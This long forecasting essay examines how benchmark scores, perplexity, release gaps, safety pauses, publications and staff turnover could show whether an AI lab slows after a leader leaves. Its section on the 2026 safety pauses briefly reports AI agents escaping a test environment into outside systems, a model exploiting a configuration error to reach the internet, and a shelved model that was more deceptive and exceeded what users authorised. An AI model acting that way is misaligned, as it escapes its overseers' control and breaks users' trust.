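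These times are optimistic. If the scatter is 3 instead of 2, the chance of detecting the slowdown after four releases in twelve months falls from 57% to 30%. The calculation also leaves out failed training runs, which can spoil a whole year. It assumes the slowdown begins on the day of the exit, although models developed under the old leaders will still be coming out after that. If the successors' first full training run takes eleven months to reach users, as GPT-4's timetable suggests, the evidence would arrive 27 to 31 months after the exit.

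A forecaster can use the same figures to update a forecast when benchmark scores show no detectable drop. After four releases in twelve months, a detectable drop would appear in 57% of real slowdowns of this size and in 2.5% of cases with no slowdown. The absence of a drop is therefore 0.44 times as likely under a slowdown (43% divided by 97.5%), and a forecaster who started with a 20% probability of a slowdown should lower it to 10%. After four releases in six months, the ratio is 0.79 and the probability should fall only to 16%, so half a year of scores is little evidence that a laboratory has survived its founder's exit.

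### How scores mislead

Benchmarks become less informative as models approach perfect scores. Under the ECI's formula, a rise from 95% to 98% on a test with a slope of 1 represents as much added capability as a rise from 50% to 72%. Errors in the test can easily hide a difference of three percentage points. If the answer key is wrong for one question in fifty, for example, a perfect model would score only 98%. As a result, a leading developer may appear to slow down while weaker rivals catch up on the same test.

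Epoch AI reduces this problem by combining many tests, but old models have scores on few of the new tests. Its interval for GPT-4 is therefore 18 points wide, compared with about 3 points for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025.

METR's time horizon has a similar ceiling. In January 2026, METR acknowledged that its revised suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Weeks later it estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was only two months older. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval was 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration might be a statistical accident. To estimate a model's horizon precisely, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest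 tasks.

The problem remained in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Once a developer's models are above the ceiling, its progress could slow by half without any visible effect on their time horizon.

Epoch AI sometimes revises the scores of older models, which can change a developer's past rate of progress. A later edition of its table puts GPT-4 Turbo at 127.6, o1-preview at 136.6 and o1 at 142.7. OpenAI's rate from April to September 2024 then becomes 21.1 points a year instead of 18.7. Taking the first score from the old edition and the second from the new one gives 21.9, higher than either. Epoch AI also lowered GPT-6 Astra from 167 to 166, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in the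 statistical method that gives the scores better-justified margins of error. Only the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 stay fixed, because they define the scale. The last row of OpenAI's table therefore mixes editions, and its rate of 14.9 could be off by a point or so.

The choice of models also matters. METR included unreleased models when it estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post, redraws METR's graph in several ways, including with only public models and with only the largest model at each date. A single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a rate 1.63 times the earlier one, also matched the data quite well. A jump and a lasting acceleration have very different implications for a forecast about a leadership change, because a jump may never happen again.

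A developer can also seem to speed up by releasing models more often. Suppose it improves by 12 points a year internally. If it releases one model a year, its best public model is on average six months old and 6 points behind its internal progress. If it starts releasing every three months, the average lag shrinks to 1.5 points, so its public score gains 4.5 points once, without any faster research. Releasing less often looks like a slowdown. Epoch AI corrects for this by drawing a straight line between successive record models, so that the score rises gradually instead of in steps. This works only for the past, because the next record model's score isn't known yet.

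A benchmark score can depend more on how testers set up the test than on the model. The same model might score 60% with the testers' standard software and 95% with software that its developer designed to help it keep track of a long task. A forecaster who compared last year's model under the standard software with this year's under the developer's would count up to 35 points of gain from the software as progress in the model.

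Smaller differences of this kind affect the ECI too. Epoch AI's table lists GPT-5.1 at the "high" reasoning setting and GPT-5.2 at "xhigh". Some of the 1.8-point difference between them may come from longer reasoning.

Developers choose the set-up, the tests and the rivals when they publish their own figures, and Meta's experience with Llama 4 shows how misleading the results can be. Independent scores are more reliable, but an overall score can still hide differences between skills. In Jaeho Lee's figures, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering, so whether OpenAI held first place depends on how much weight software gets.

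High scores also don't guarantee useful work. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own staff, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that top the ECI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks models can complete inside those companies are much shorter than METR's chart implies. He adds that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Benchmarks can still be used to compare developers if they overstate every developer's ability by the same amount, but not if one developer trains its models harder for the tests than the others do, which outsiders can rarely detect.

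### OpenAI's perplexity series

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure that avoids several of these faults. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, reports how well its models predict text at the end of pretraining, before any later training. A model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

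$$
L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{L}
$$

If a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to three successive correct tokens, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average is 0.77, and the perplexity is 2.15. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, stresses that perplexity measures prediction and not success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how closely it still tracks a model's apparent usefulness.

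OpenAI tests its models on a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of their training. On this code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, the first to solve important open problems in mathematics, had about 0.76. So the typical probability the models gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

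This series gives a very different picture of OpenAI's history from the ECI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, and that gains resumed with GPT-5.3. Over the same interval, OpenAI's ECI score rose by 26 points. The slow period in perplexity began before either exit, and OpenAI was making its gains in reasoning, which Pachocki says greatly increases what a model can do without reducing perplexity. A forecaster who had seen only the perplexity series in 2025 might have mistakenly concluded that OpenAI had stalled when it lost its chief scientist.

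Despite this blind spot, perplexity could reveal a slowdown in pretraining earlier than released models do. A developer can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, which for GPT-4 was seven months before public release. OpenAI's plot already includes an unreleased internal model. Later training and better surrounding software can keep users of a finished model from noticing weak pretraining, but they don't affect perplexity measured at the end of pretraining. No model is near a perfect score, so the measure has not saturated as ordinary benchmarks do.

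How much sooner a forecaster could detect a slowdown depends on how widely models scatter around the trend, which nobody has estimated for this series. Suppose the fall in log-perplexity slowed from 0.156 a year to 0.083, the same proportional drop as from 15 ECI points to 8. Even if the earlier rate were known exactly, a forecaster with four models in twelve months would need a scatter of about 0.02 or less to have an 80% chance of detecting the slowdown. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, so a scatter that small is plausible but far from certain. The main gain would come from seeing each model months earlier.

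The series could mislead a forecaster for several reasons. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would alter the average. He also reports that Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that the held-out set is small. The set also contains only code, so a developer could lower the number by training on more code without making the model better at anything else. Finally, some of any text is unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a floor, though its level is unknown. As models approach it, log-perplexity will fall more slowly even if research continues at full speed, and a forecaster could mistake this slowdown for the effect of a leader's departure.

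Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to AI systems automating the work. If he is right, the series also lags behind the decisions that produce it, so a leader's departure might not affect it for a year or more. He has an interest in this conclusion because he runs the research that the series measures.

Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures. Each developer uses its own data and its own way of splitting text, so scores from different developers would not be directly comparable, but a forecaster needs only one developer's series over time to detect a slowdown. OpenAI released its figures after its best year for pretraining since the series began, and a developer whose pretraining had stalled after a leader left would have much less reason to publish.

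## Reading release dates, delays and pauses

OpenAI's record gives little support to the idea that a long gap between releases means progress has slowed. Commentators often look at release dates because benchmark scores can take more than a year to reveal a slowdown. If a developer that used to release a model every two months has released nothing for four, they suspect that something is wrong. But one OpenAI gap of nearly four months ended with GPT-5. Between mid-July and mid-November 2026, OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a planned model, yet it never went longer than 75 days without a main release. In the autumn of 2025, it kept to its usual schedule during four months of unusually slow progress.

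### What counts as a release

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 along with two cheaper versions, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. Epoch AI scores GPT-5 at 150.0 on the ECI, mini at 142.0 and nano at 138.8. Mini was slightly weaker than o1, which was then eight months old, and nano was clearly weaker. A forecaster who counts every version would record three releases that day, while one who counts only flagships (the developer's most capable general models) would record one.

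The choice between counting only flagships and counting every version matters most when a developer seems quiet. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, later that month, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports that OpenAI upgraded Sol to GPT-6.1 at its developer conference on 29 September. The next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. The longest gap between releases in that period was 75 days counting only flagships and 49 days counting every version.

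Flagships are better for forecasting decline, because a developer can release cheap versions of an old model at any time. But forecasters can't identify flagships by name. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's best model in the summer of 2026, but by November OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented the new Sol as the model for everyday work.

### How surprising is a silence of 112 days?

OpenAI released new flagships, or stronger versions of them, on 7 August, 6 October and 11 December 2025, and on 5 February, 5 March, 23 April, 9 July and 3 September 2026. The gaps between releases were 60, 66, 56, 28, 49, 77 and 56 days, with a mean of 56 and a standard deviation of about 15. This list leaves out GPT-5.1, from November 2025, which had almost the same ECI score as GPT-5. Including it would cut the mean to 49 days.

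Suppose OpenAI had then released nothing for 112 days, twice the usual gap. If releases come at random, at an average rate of one every 56 days, the chance that a given gap lasts longer than $t$ days is $e^{-t/56}$, so

$$
P(\text{gap}>112)=e^{-112/56}=e^{-2}\approx 13.5\%
$$

If releases are as regular as these eight, a gap of 112 days is far more surprising. A normal curve with a mean of 56 and a standard deviation of 15.2 puts the chance at about 1 in 9,000. That is too precise, because both numbers come from only seven gaps and could easily be wrong. Student's t-distribution allows for this. The silence lies

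$$
\frac{112-56}{15.2\,\sqrt{1+1/7}}\approx 3.45
$$

units above the mean, and with seven gaps the chance of a result at least that high is about 0.7%, or 1 in 150.

The two answers differ by a factor of 20 because, when releases are random, the time since the last one doesn't change the chance of a new one. After 56 quiet days, the chance of another 56 is 37%, the same as on the first day, so a release is never overdue. With a regular schedule, a release is overdue soon after day 56, and each further quiet day is harder to explain. Random gaps also have a standard deviation equal to their mean, so a gap of 112 days is only one standard deviation above average.

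The timing of OpenAI's recent releases is unlikely to be random. If seven random gaps add up to 392 days, the chance that every one of them lasts at least 28 days is $(1-7\times28/392)^6$, or 1 in 64. But the regularity is only a year old. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and GPT-5 113 days later, on 7 August, with only o3-pro, a slower version of o3, in between. A forecaster who gave a gap that long a 1 in 150 chance would have been alarmed just before OpenAI released the model with the highest ECI score at the time.

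OpenAI's main releases from o1-preview in September 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 gaps between them, one of which was longer than 112 days. Adding one imaginary long gap and one imaginary short gap, as in the base rate estimate, gives 2 in 14, or 14%. The estimate for random releases is almost the same, so it is the safer one to use.

A long silence that begins on the day a leader leaves is strong evidence of a halt. A developer that has halted would almost certainly be silent for 112 days, and one that hasn't would be silent that long 13.5% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is about 7. A 20% prior probability of a halt then rises to 65%, unless the silence has another explanation. The evidence is much weaker if the forecaster looks for a long silence at any time in the following year. With seven random gaps between releases, the chance that at least one is longer than 112 days is 64% even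 if the developer hasn't halted. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.6, and the probability rises from 20% to 28%.

### Frequent releases can hide a slowdown

A developer that wants to look busy can release small updates. The table compares the number of OpenAI's main releases with the ECI points they added. The first row counts o1, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5, and the other rows use the dates above.

| Period | Days | Releases | Points gained | Points per release | Points a year |
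|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview to GPT-5 | 329 | 4 | 14.8 | 3.7 | 16 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | 126 | 2 | about 2 | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 210 | 4 | about 10 | 2.5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 56 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 26 |

Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released 6.5 main models a year, up by about half from 4.4 a year in the period before. Over the same two periods, its yearly gain in ECI points fell slightly, from 16.4 to 14.9, so more frequent releases did not mean faster progress by that measure.

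The second row shows a slowdown that release dates alone would not reveal. OpenAI's releases in October and December 2025 were on schedule, but together they added about 2 points, a third of its usual pace, and Google had overtaken it by the end of the year. The true pace may have been somewhat higher, because 2 points is within the margin of error for a single model and GPT-5.2's score comes from an older edition of the index than Sol's.

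Model names are no better a guide to the size of an improvement. OpenAI gained about 10 points between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol without changing the main version number, then changed it for a model that added 4. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap", and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it came from the company's largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips. But Willison points out that Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index at the time. A forecasting question that used that index to decide whether progress had halted would not have counted GPT-6 Astra as a better model.

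That index has since changed too. In November Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6.2 Astra at 62, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra, whose score had dropped from 61 in September to about 57. Subtracting September's 61 from November's 62 would give a gain of only 1 point.

Cheaper versions of a model can also look like progress in capability. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index at about 15% of the cost per task. This is only an efficiency gain, because OpenAI had already reached that level of capability in September.

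### The wait for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Two weeks after Ilya Sutskever left in May 2024, OpenAI announced that it had recently begun training its next frontier model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it’s charting a "path to AGI"*. OpenAI did not release GPT-4.5 until February 2025, or GPT-5 until August. Altman had said in February that OpenAI would fold o3 into GPT-5, but in April he said it would release o3 separately and delay GPT-5 by a few months.

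The delay reflected a real problem. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI made mainly by scaling up pretraining, scored about 137 on the ECI, 5 points below o1, an older model. There was good reason to think that pretraining at OpenAI had stopped producing worthwhile gains, and OpenAI's own perplexity figures later supported this view.

But OpenAI had found another way to improve its models. In the 14 months between its announcement and GPT-5's release, its best ECI score rose by almost 22 points, mostly because of reasoning models. A forecaster who tracked only when OpenAI would release a model called GPT-5 would have seen a long delay and missed this progress. The delay to Google's Gemini models before Hassabis stepped down should also be compared with changes in Google's best score, because a late model is evidence about one project and a developer usually has several.

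### The safety pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research", but Fortune reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

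OpenAI was also cautious because it thought that Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the delay may have been the first public case of a frontier lab slowing down a model because of cyber risks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release, and restarted the large run on 28 August.

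GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, 56 days after the previous flagship, which is exactly the average gap. Nobody could have told from the dates alone that OpenAI had paused anything.

A second pause followed on 20 September, after a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said that it resumed frontier training on 1 October, after using teams of its own agents to look for weaknesses in its defences. It did not announce the resumption until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could reasonably have believed that training was still paused.

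OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead in November, 75 days after its previous flagship. Under the t-distribution used above, a gap at least that long has about a one in seven chance of occurring even if OpenAI keeps to its regular schedule.

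Anthropic also paused some work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It has kept releasing models since, and its Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index in November. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra matches Fable 5.2 on the ECI, where OpenAI led Anthropic by 2 points in September. Because both companies paused work, that small shift is hard to attribute to OpenAI's pauses.

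If OpenAI's chief scientist had left in July 2026, commentators could have blamed the departure for two training pauses, a shelved model and a shrinking lead, though all of these had another cause. But forecasters shouldn't accept every safety explanation, because a developer with a disappointing model has an obvious reason to say it cancelled the model for safety.

The evidence for OpenAI's security problems is good. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. The evidence for why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra depends much more on the company's word. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra still often does more than users asked for, one of the faults OpenAI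 gave as a reason for shelving its predecessor. Perhaps the shelved model was much worse, or perhaps OpenAI had other reasons.

### How a question should treat a pause

It is better to settle the three questions on released models, whatever the cause of a delay, and to record pauses separately. If a safety pause voided a question, any developer could avoid a bad result by announcing one. A leadership change can also lead to a pause, for example if the new head of research is more cautious, and the questions should include that effect.

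For a slowdown, the forecaster can also publish a second answer with a lower threshold. If $G$ is the yearly gain that the earlier trend predicts and $d$ is the number of days for which the developer paused its most advanced training, the adjusted threshold is

$$
0.75\,G\left(1-\frac{d}{365}\right)
$$

OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days. With a trend of 15 points a year, adjusting for them lowers the threshold from 11.25 points to 10.5. This is generous to OpenAI, because some training continued in August. If progress falls below the original threshold but not the adjusted one, the pauses are enough to explain the slowdown. If it falls below both, something else also slowed progress. The forecaster should count only days with published start and end dates, because a developer could otherwise claim afterwards that it had paused for longer than it did.

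A pause alone rarely changes the answer. A developer improving at a steady rate would have to stop completely for three months to lose a quarter of its yearly gain, and a 25-day pause would set OpenAI back about 1 point. Shelving a flagship can have a larger effect. OpenAI's recent flagships added between 1 and 4 points each, so if the question ends before a replacement arrives, one missing release could erase the whole 3.75-point margin between the trend and the threshold. For example, moving the end date of a question about OpenAI from 31 October 2026 to a month later would have replaced GPT-6 Astra's score with GPT-6.2 Astra's.

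A developer can measure a model's perplexity before release, so publishing it could help outsiders tell whether the developer is withholding a model or has none to release. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing development across the industry. If a developer shelved a model but published its perplexity, outsiders could see whether pretraining was still improving. They would learn less about a pause in reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

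The chance of a pause also belongs in the forecast itself. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of a long pause in the next year, a 40% chance of a slowdown if it happens, and a 20% chance if it does not. (These numbers are invented.) The overall probability of a slowdown is then

$$
0.3\times0.4+0.7\times0.2=26\%
$$

Six points of that come from the possibility of a pause and would remain even if no leader had left. In September 2026 Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. If the whole industry follows their advice, many developers will fall below their earlier trends at once, and the forecaster will need to compare the developer's pace with its rivals' to identify any effect of the leadership change.

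## Reading published research, hiring, departures and computing budgets

Benchmarks and release dates show a slowdown only after it has reached the public, so forecasters also track research, staff and chips for earlier warning. Most of these figures arrive late, and several have been misleading. Google DeepMind published fewer papers while its models improved, and OpenAI's progress sped up after it lost more than half the people who wrote one of its best-known papers. Only the loss of training funds has a good record as a predictor, and it predicts a halt far better than a slowdown.

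### Published research

Anyone can count a developer's papers in OpenAlex, a free database of research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025, collected from OpenAlex and the companies' websites. It divides credit for each paper in proportion to the number of authors from each institution, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

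Google DeepMind had 969 papers by this count, OpenAI 64 and Anthropic 62. Google's best ECI score was nevertheless lower than OpenAI's in both September 2024 and September 2025, so the count does not reliably rank developers by capability. A fall in a developer's own output is not a reliable sign of slowing progress either. Strauss and colleagues found that output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, but Google's best ECI score rose by 13.9 points in the year from September 2024, about as much as its main rivals' scores.

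Some of the fall may only reflect a database that was slow to add recent papers. Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published less in 2024 by this count, though the universities had no obvious reason to do so during a boom. Strauss and colleagues note that their data also seem to lack OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations. The OpenAI papers they did count have 17,709 citations in total.

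Google DeepMind also became more secretive. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported new restrictions on its researchers. Seven current and former scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, adds that some sensitive papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication. OpenAI releases about three flagship models in six months, so a paper held back that long may describe methods already used in several models. Google also published a six-page summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's testing three weeks after the public could use the model, according to Fortune (2025).

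A developer's secrecy is weak evidence about its progress, because both successful and failing developers practise it. Stanford HAI, a research institute, scores companies on how much they disclose. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. Meta had just released Llama 4, which failed, while OpenAI released GPT-5, which had the highest ECI score of its day. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) even finds that the most capable systems are the least transparent.

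Investors also seem to give little weight to published research. A team led by John Ioannidis of Stanford studied 317 AI companies worth over $1 billion and found a correlation of 0.017 between valuation and number of papers, according to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*. The study has not been peer reviewed. It also found only eight people with five or more papers at OpenAI, which has about 4,500 staff. A forecaster who tracks a laboratory's talent through its papers will therefore miss most of its staff.

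Outside testing may also become harder to follow. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, wanted significant control over what their evaluators could publish.

Changes in publication rules may matter more for their effect on staff. Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical careers, told Nolan that Google DeepMind's hiring worsened at about the time it tightened its publication rules. Researchers who want to publish may prefer to work elsewhere. But both changes coincided with Google's push to turn research into products, so the rules may not have been the cause.

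### Who left, who followed and where they went

In October 2024 WIRED reported that fewer than half of the 31 people listed as authors on an early OpenAI GPT model still worked at the company. The number matches the GPT-3 paper of May 2020, which lists 31 authors, including Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever. A reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had lost much of its expertise and would decline.

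It is roughly what ordinary turnover would produce. Of the people OpenAI hired between 2021 and early 2023, 67% were still there two years later, according to data from the venture capital firm SignalFire in TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. If the 31 authors left at the same rate over the 4.4 years between the paper and the WIRED article, the expected number remaining is

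$$
31\times 0.67^{\,4.4/2}\approx 13
$$

If each author leaves independently at that rate, the chance that 15 or fewer remain is about 83%. So even if every slowdown produced the headline, its likelihood ratio would be at most $1/0.83\approx1.2$. A forecaster who gave OpenAI a 20% chance of a slowdown should have raised it to at most 23%. Treating departures as independent is an approximation, since several authors left together to found Anthropic, and new hires may leave at a different rate from veterans.

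OpenAI sped up after September 2024, so even that small move was in the wrong direction. The count also ignored arrivals, though OpenAI had grown from about 770 employees to 1,700 in the year before the article. Some of the authors, including Amodei, had been gone for nearly four years, so GPT-4 was already evidence of how OpenAI managed without them.

The same check can be applied to AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Nolan reports that 13 of the 29 people named on its 2021 paper have left. At the 78% two-year retention rate SignalFire found for Google DeepMind, about 15 would remain after five years, close to the 16 who have stayed. But the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Google DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other work in the previous year, so the number who left understates how far the team has dispersed.

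An author count mixes people who mattered to the next model with people who did not. Recording three facts about each exit is better: whether the person directed the training of the main models or controlled chips, whether colleagues followed within a few months, and where the person went. The person's role helps in judging the risk of a slowdown. Followers matter most for forecasting a halt, because Adept and Character.AI stopped developing their own large models after whole teams left with their founders. A move to a direct rival raises the risk that the developer will lose rank.

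Departures of safety staff show why forecasters need to record the role of each person who leaves. In August 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that nearly half of the company's staff working on the long-term risks of AI had left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). A month later, Fortune (2024) reported that three of OpenAI's 11 founders remained, one of them on sabbatical. Recruiters and investors told Business Insider that October that the departures might be only beginning, but OpenAI's models improved faster over the following year.

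Losing safety staff could slow a developer indirectly, because a smaller safety team might miss a security fault that later forces a pause. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 after its agents got out of their test environments, but nobody has shown that the 2024 departures contributed. A forecaster who believes there is a link should raise the estimated chance of a pause without changing the estimate of research speed.

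Many more people left OpenAI in 2026. The table sorts the eleven people named in Mint, plus Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who left in January.

| Role | Who left OpenAI in 2026 | Likely effect on its best model within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Main model research | Jerry Tworek, head of the reasoning team | Some |
| Other research and hardware | Kevin Weil (AI for science), Bill Peebles (research scientist), Caitlin Kalinowski (robotics and consumer hardware) | Little |
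| Safety, ethics and policy | Johannes Heidecke, David Robinson, Chloé Bakalar, Joshua Achiam | Little, except through a pause |
| Commercial and business products | Brad Lightcap, Denise Dresser, Kate Rouch, Srinivas Narayanan | Almost none |

Of the twelve people who left, only Jerry Tworek ran a team at the centre of model research, and Mint's list of prominent exits does not include him. He helped to build GPT-4 and was in the core group behind o1 and o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. His exit does not count as a leadership change as defined here, because he was not head of research and there is no report of a team leaving with him. OpenAI's best ECI score rose by about 14 points between December 2025 and September 2026, although much of the work behind that gain must have begun before he left.

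Where the departing staff went is a little more worrying for OpenAI's rank. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how ChatGPT responds to users in mental distress, joined Anthropic, according to TechBriefly (2026). *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) also reports that several former OpenAI staff had gone there by July. But hiring someone who works on safety helps a rival much less with its next training run than hiring someone like Tworek would.

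A rival may also have to wait to benefit from a hire. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes Google DeepMind using non-compete clauses to keep some leavers out of rival companies for months, and some senior researchers out for a year on full pay. The old employer loses the person's work at once, but the rival may wait a year for it, so a twelve-month question about loss of rank could close before the rival has gained anything.

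### Hiring, retention and staff flows

Companies rarely publish their turnover, so data firms reconstruct it from public career profiles. The main company-level figures come from SignalFire's 2025 report and Zeki's August 2026 analysis of 20,900 people at ten companies.

| Measure | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still employed after two years, hired 2021 to early 2023 (SignalFire) | 80% | 78% | 67% | 64% |
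| Researchers and advanced engineers hired for each one who left (Zeki) | 22 (2025) | 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 5.7 (2025) | 3 (2025) |
| Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) | 152% | 27% | 97% | not given |

The retention rates lag well behind current conditions, because they cover people who joined up to five years ago and the two years of observation ended in early 2025. OpenAI and Meta had the lowest rates, just before OpenAI released GPT-5 and Meta released Llama 4. Google DeepMind's rate was almost level with Anthropic's, whereas Zeki's figures for 2026 show the two far apart.

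The ratio of hires to leavers is more current, but it depends on growth as much as on morale. If a laboratory's staff grows by a fraction $g$ in a year while a fraction $q$ leaves, it has to hire $g+q$, so

$$
\frac{\text{hires}}{\text{leavers}}=\frac{g+q}{q}=1+\frac{g}{q}
$$

A laboratory that loses 12% of its staff each year and grows by 60% hires six people for every one who leaves. If growth slows to 12%, the ratio of hires to departures drops to two, even though employees are no more likely to leave. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Slower growth could explain much of that fall. The 2023 figure may also be too high, because Google merged its two AI laboratories that quarter and transfers may have been counted as hires.

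Zeki also found that 19.2% of the people who left Google DeepMind over twelve months specialised in large language models and multimodal systems (which handle images and sound as well as text), against 15.6% of those who joined. Nolan reports this as a net loss, but Google DeepMind probably gained specialists overall, even as its workforce became less specialised in language models. If two people joined for every one who left, 100 departures took away about 19 such specialists and 200 arrivals brought about 31. These data can't show whether the new specialists are as good as those who left.

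Ratios of staff moves between rivals mislead in a similar way, partly because they depend on the size of each laboratory. In the SignalFire figures that TechRepublic reports, about eight engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for each one who went the other way, and the ratio for moves between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11 to 1. SignalFire said it had expected some of this, since Anthropic was the fashionable newcomer and Google DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff. If a laboratory of 5,000 and one of 500 each lose 2% of their people to the other, 100 go one way and 10 the other, so the ratio is 10 to 1 even though both staffs are equally likely to switch.

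Of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Nolan, so 60% joined one of these three rivals. When forecasting a developer's rank among its rivals, that share is more useful than the number who left.

Zeki's method leaves out managers and executives, so its data would not show the departure of a chief scientist who manages people. The data do cover the staff whom a leader might take along, but a forecaster has to add the leaders by hand. A dataset built on changes of employer could also miss many of the people who join Google DeepMind from elsewhere in Google. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, lists internal transfer as Google DeepMind's largest source of recruits, while Anthropic and OpenAI hire most often from Google.

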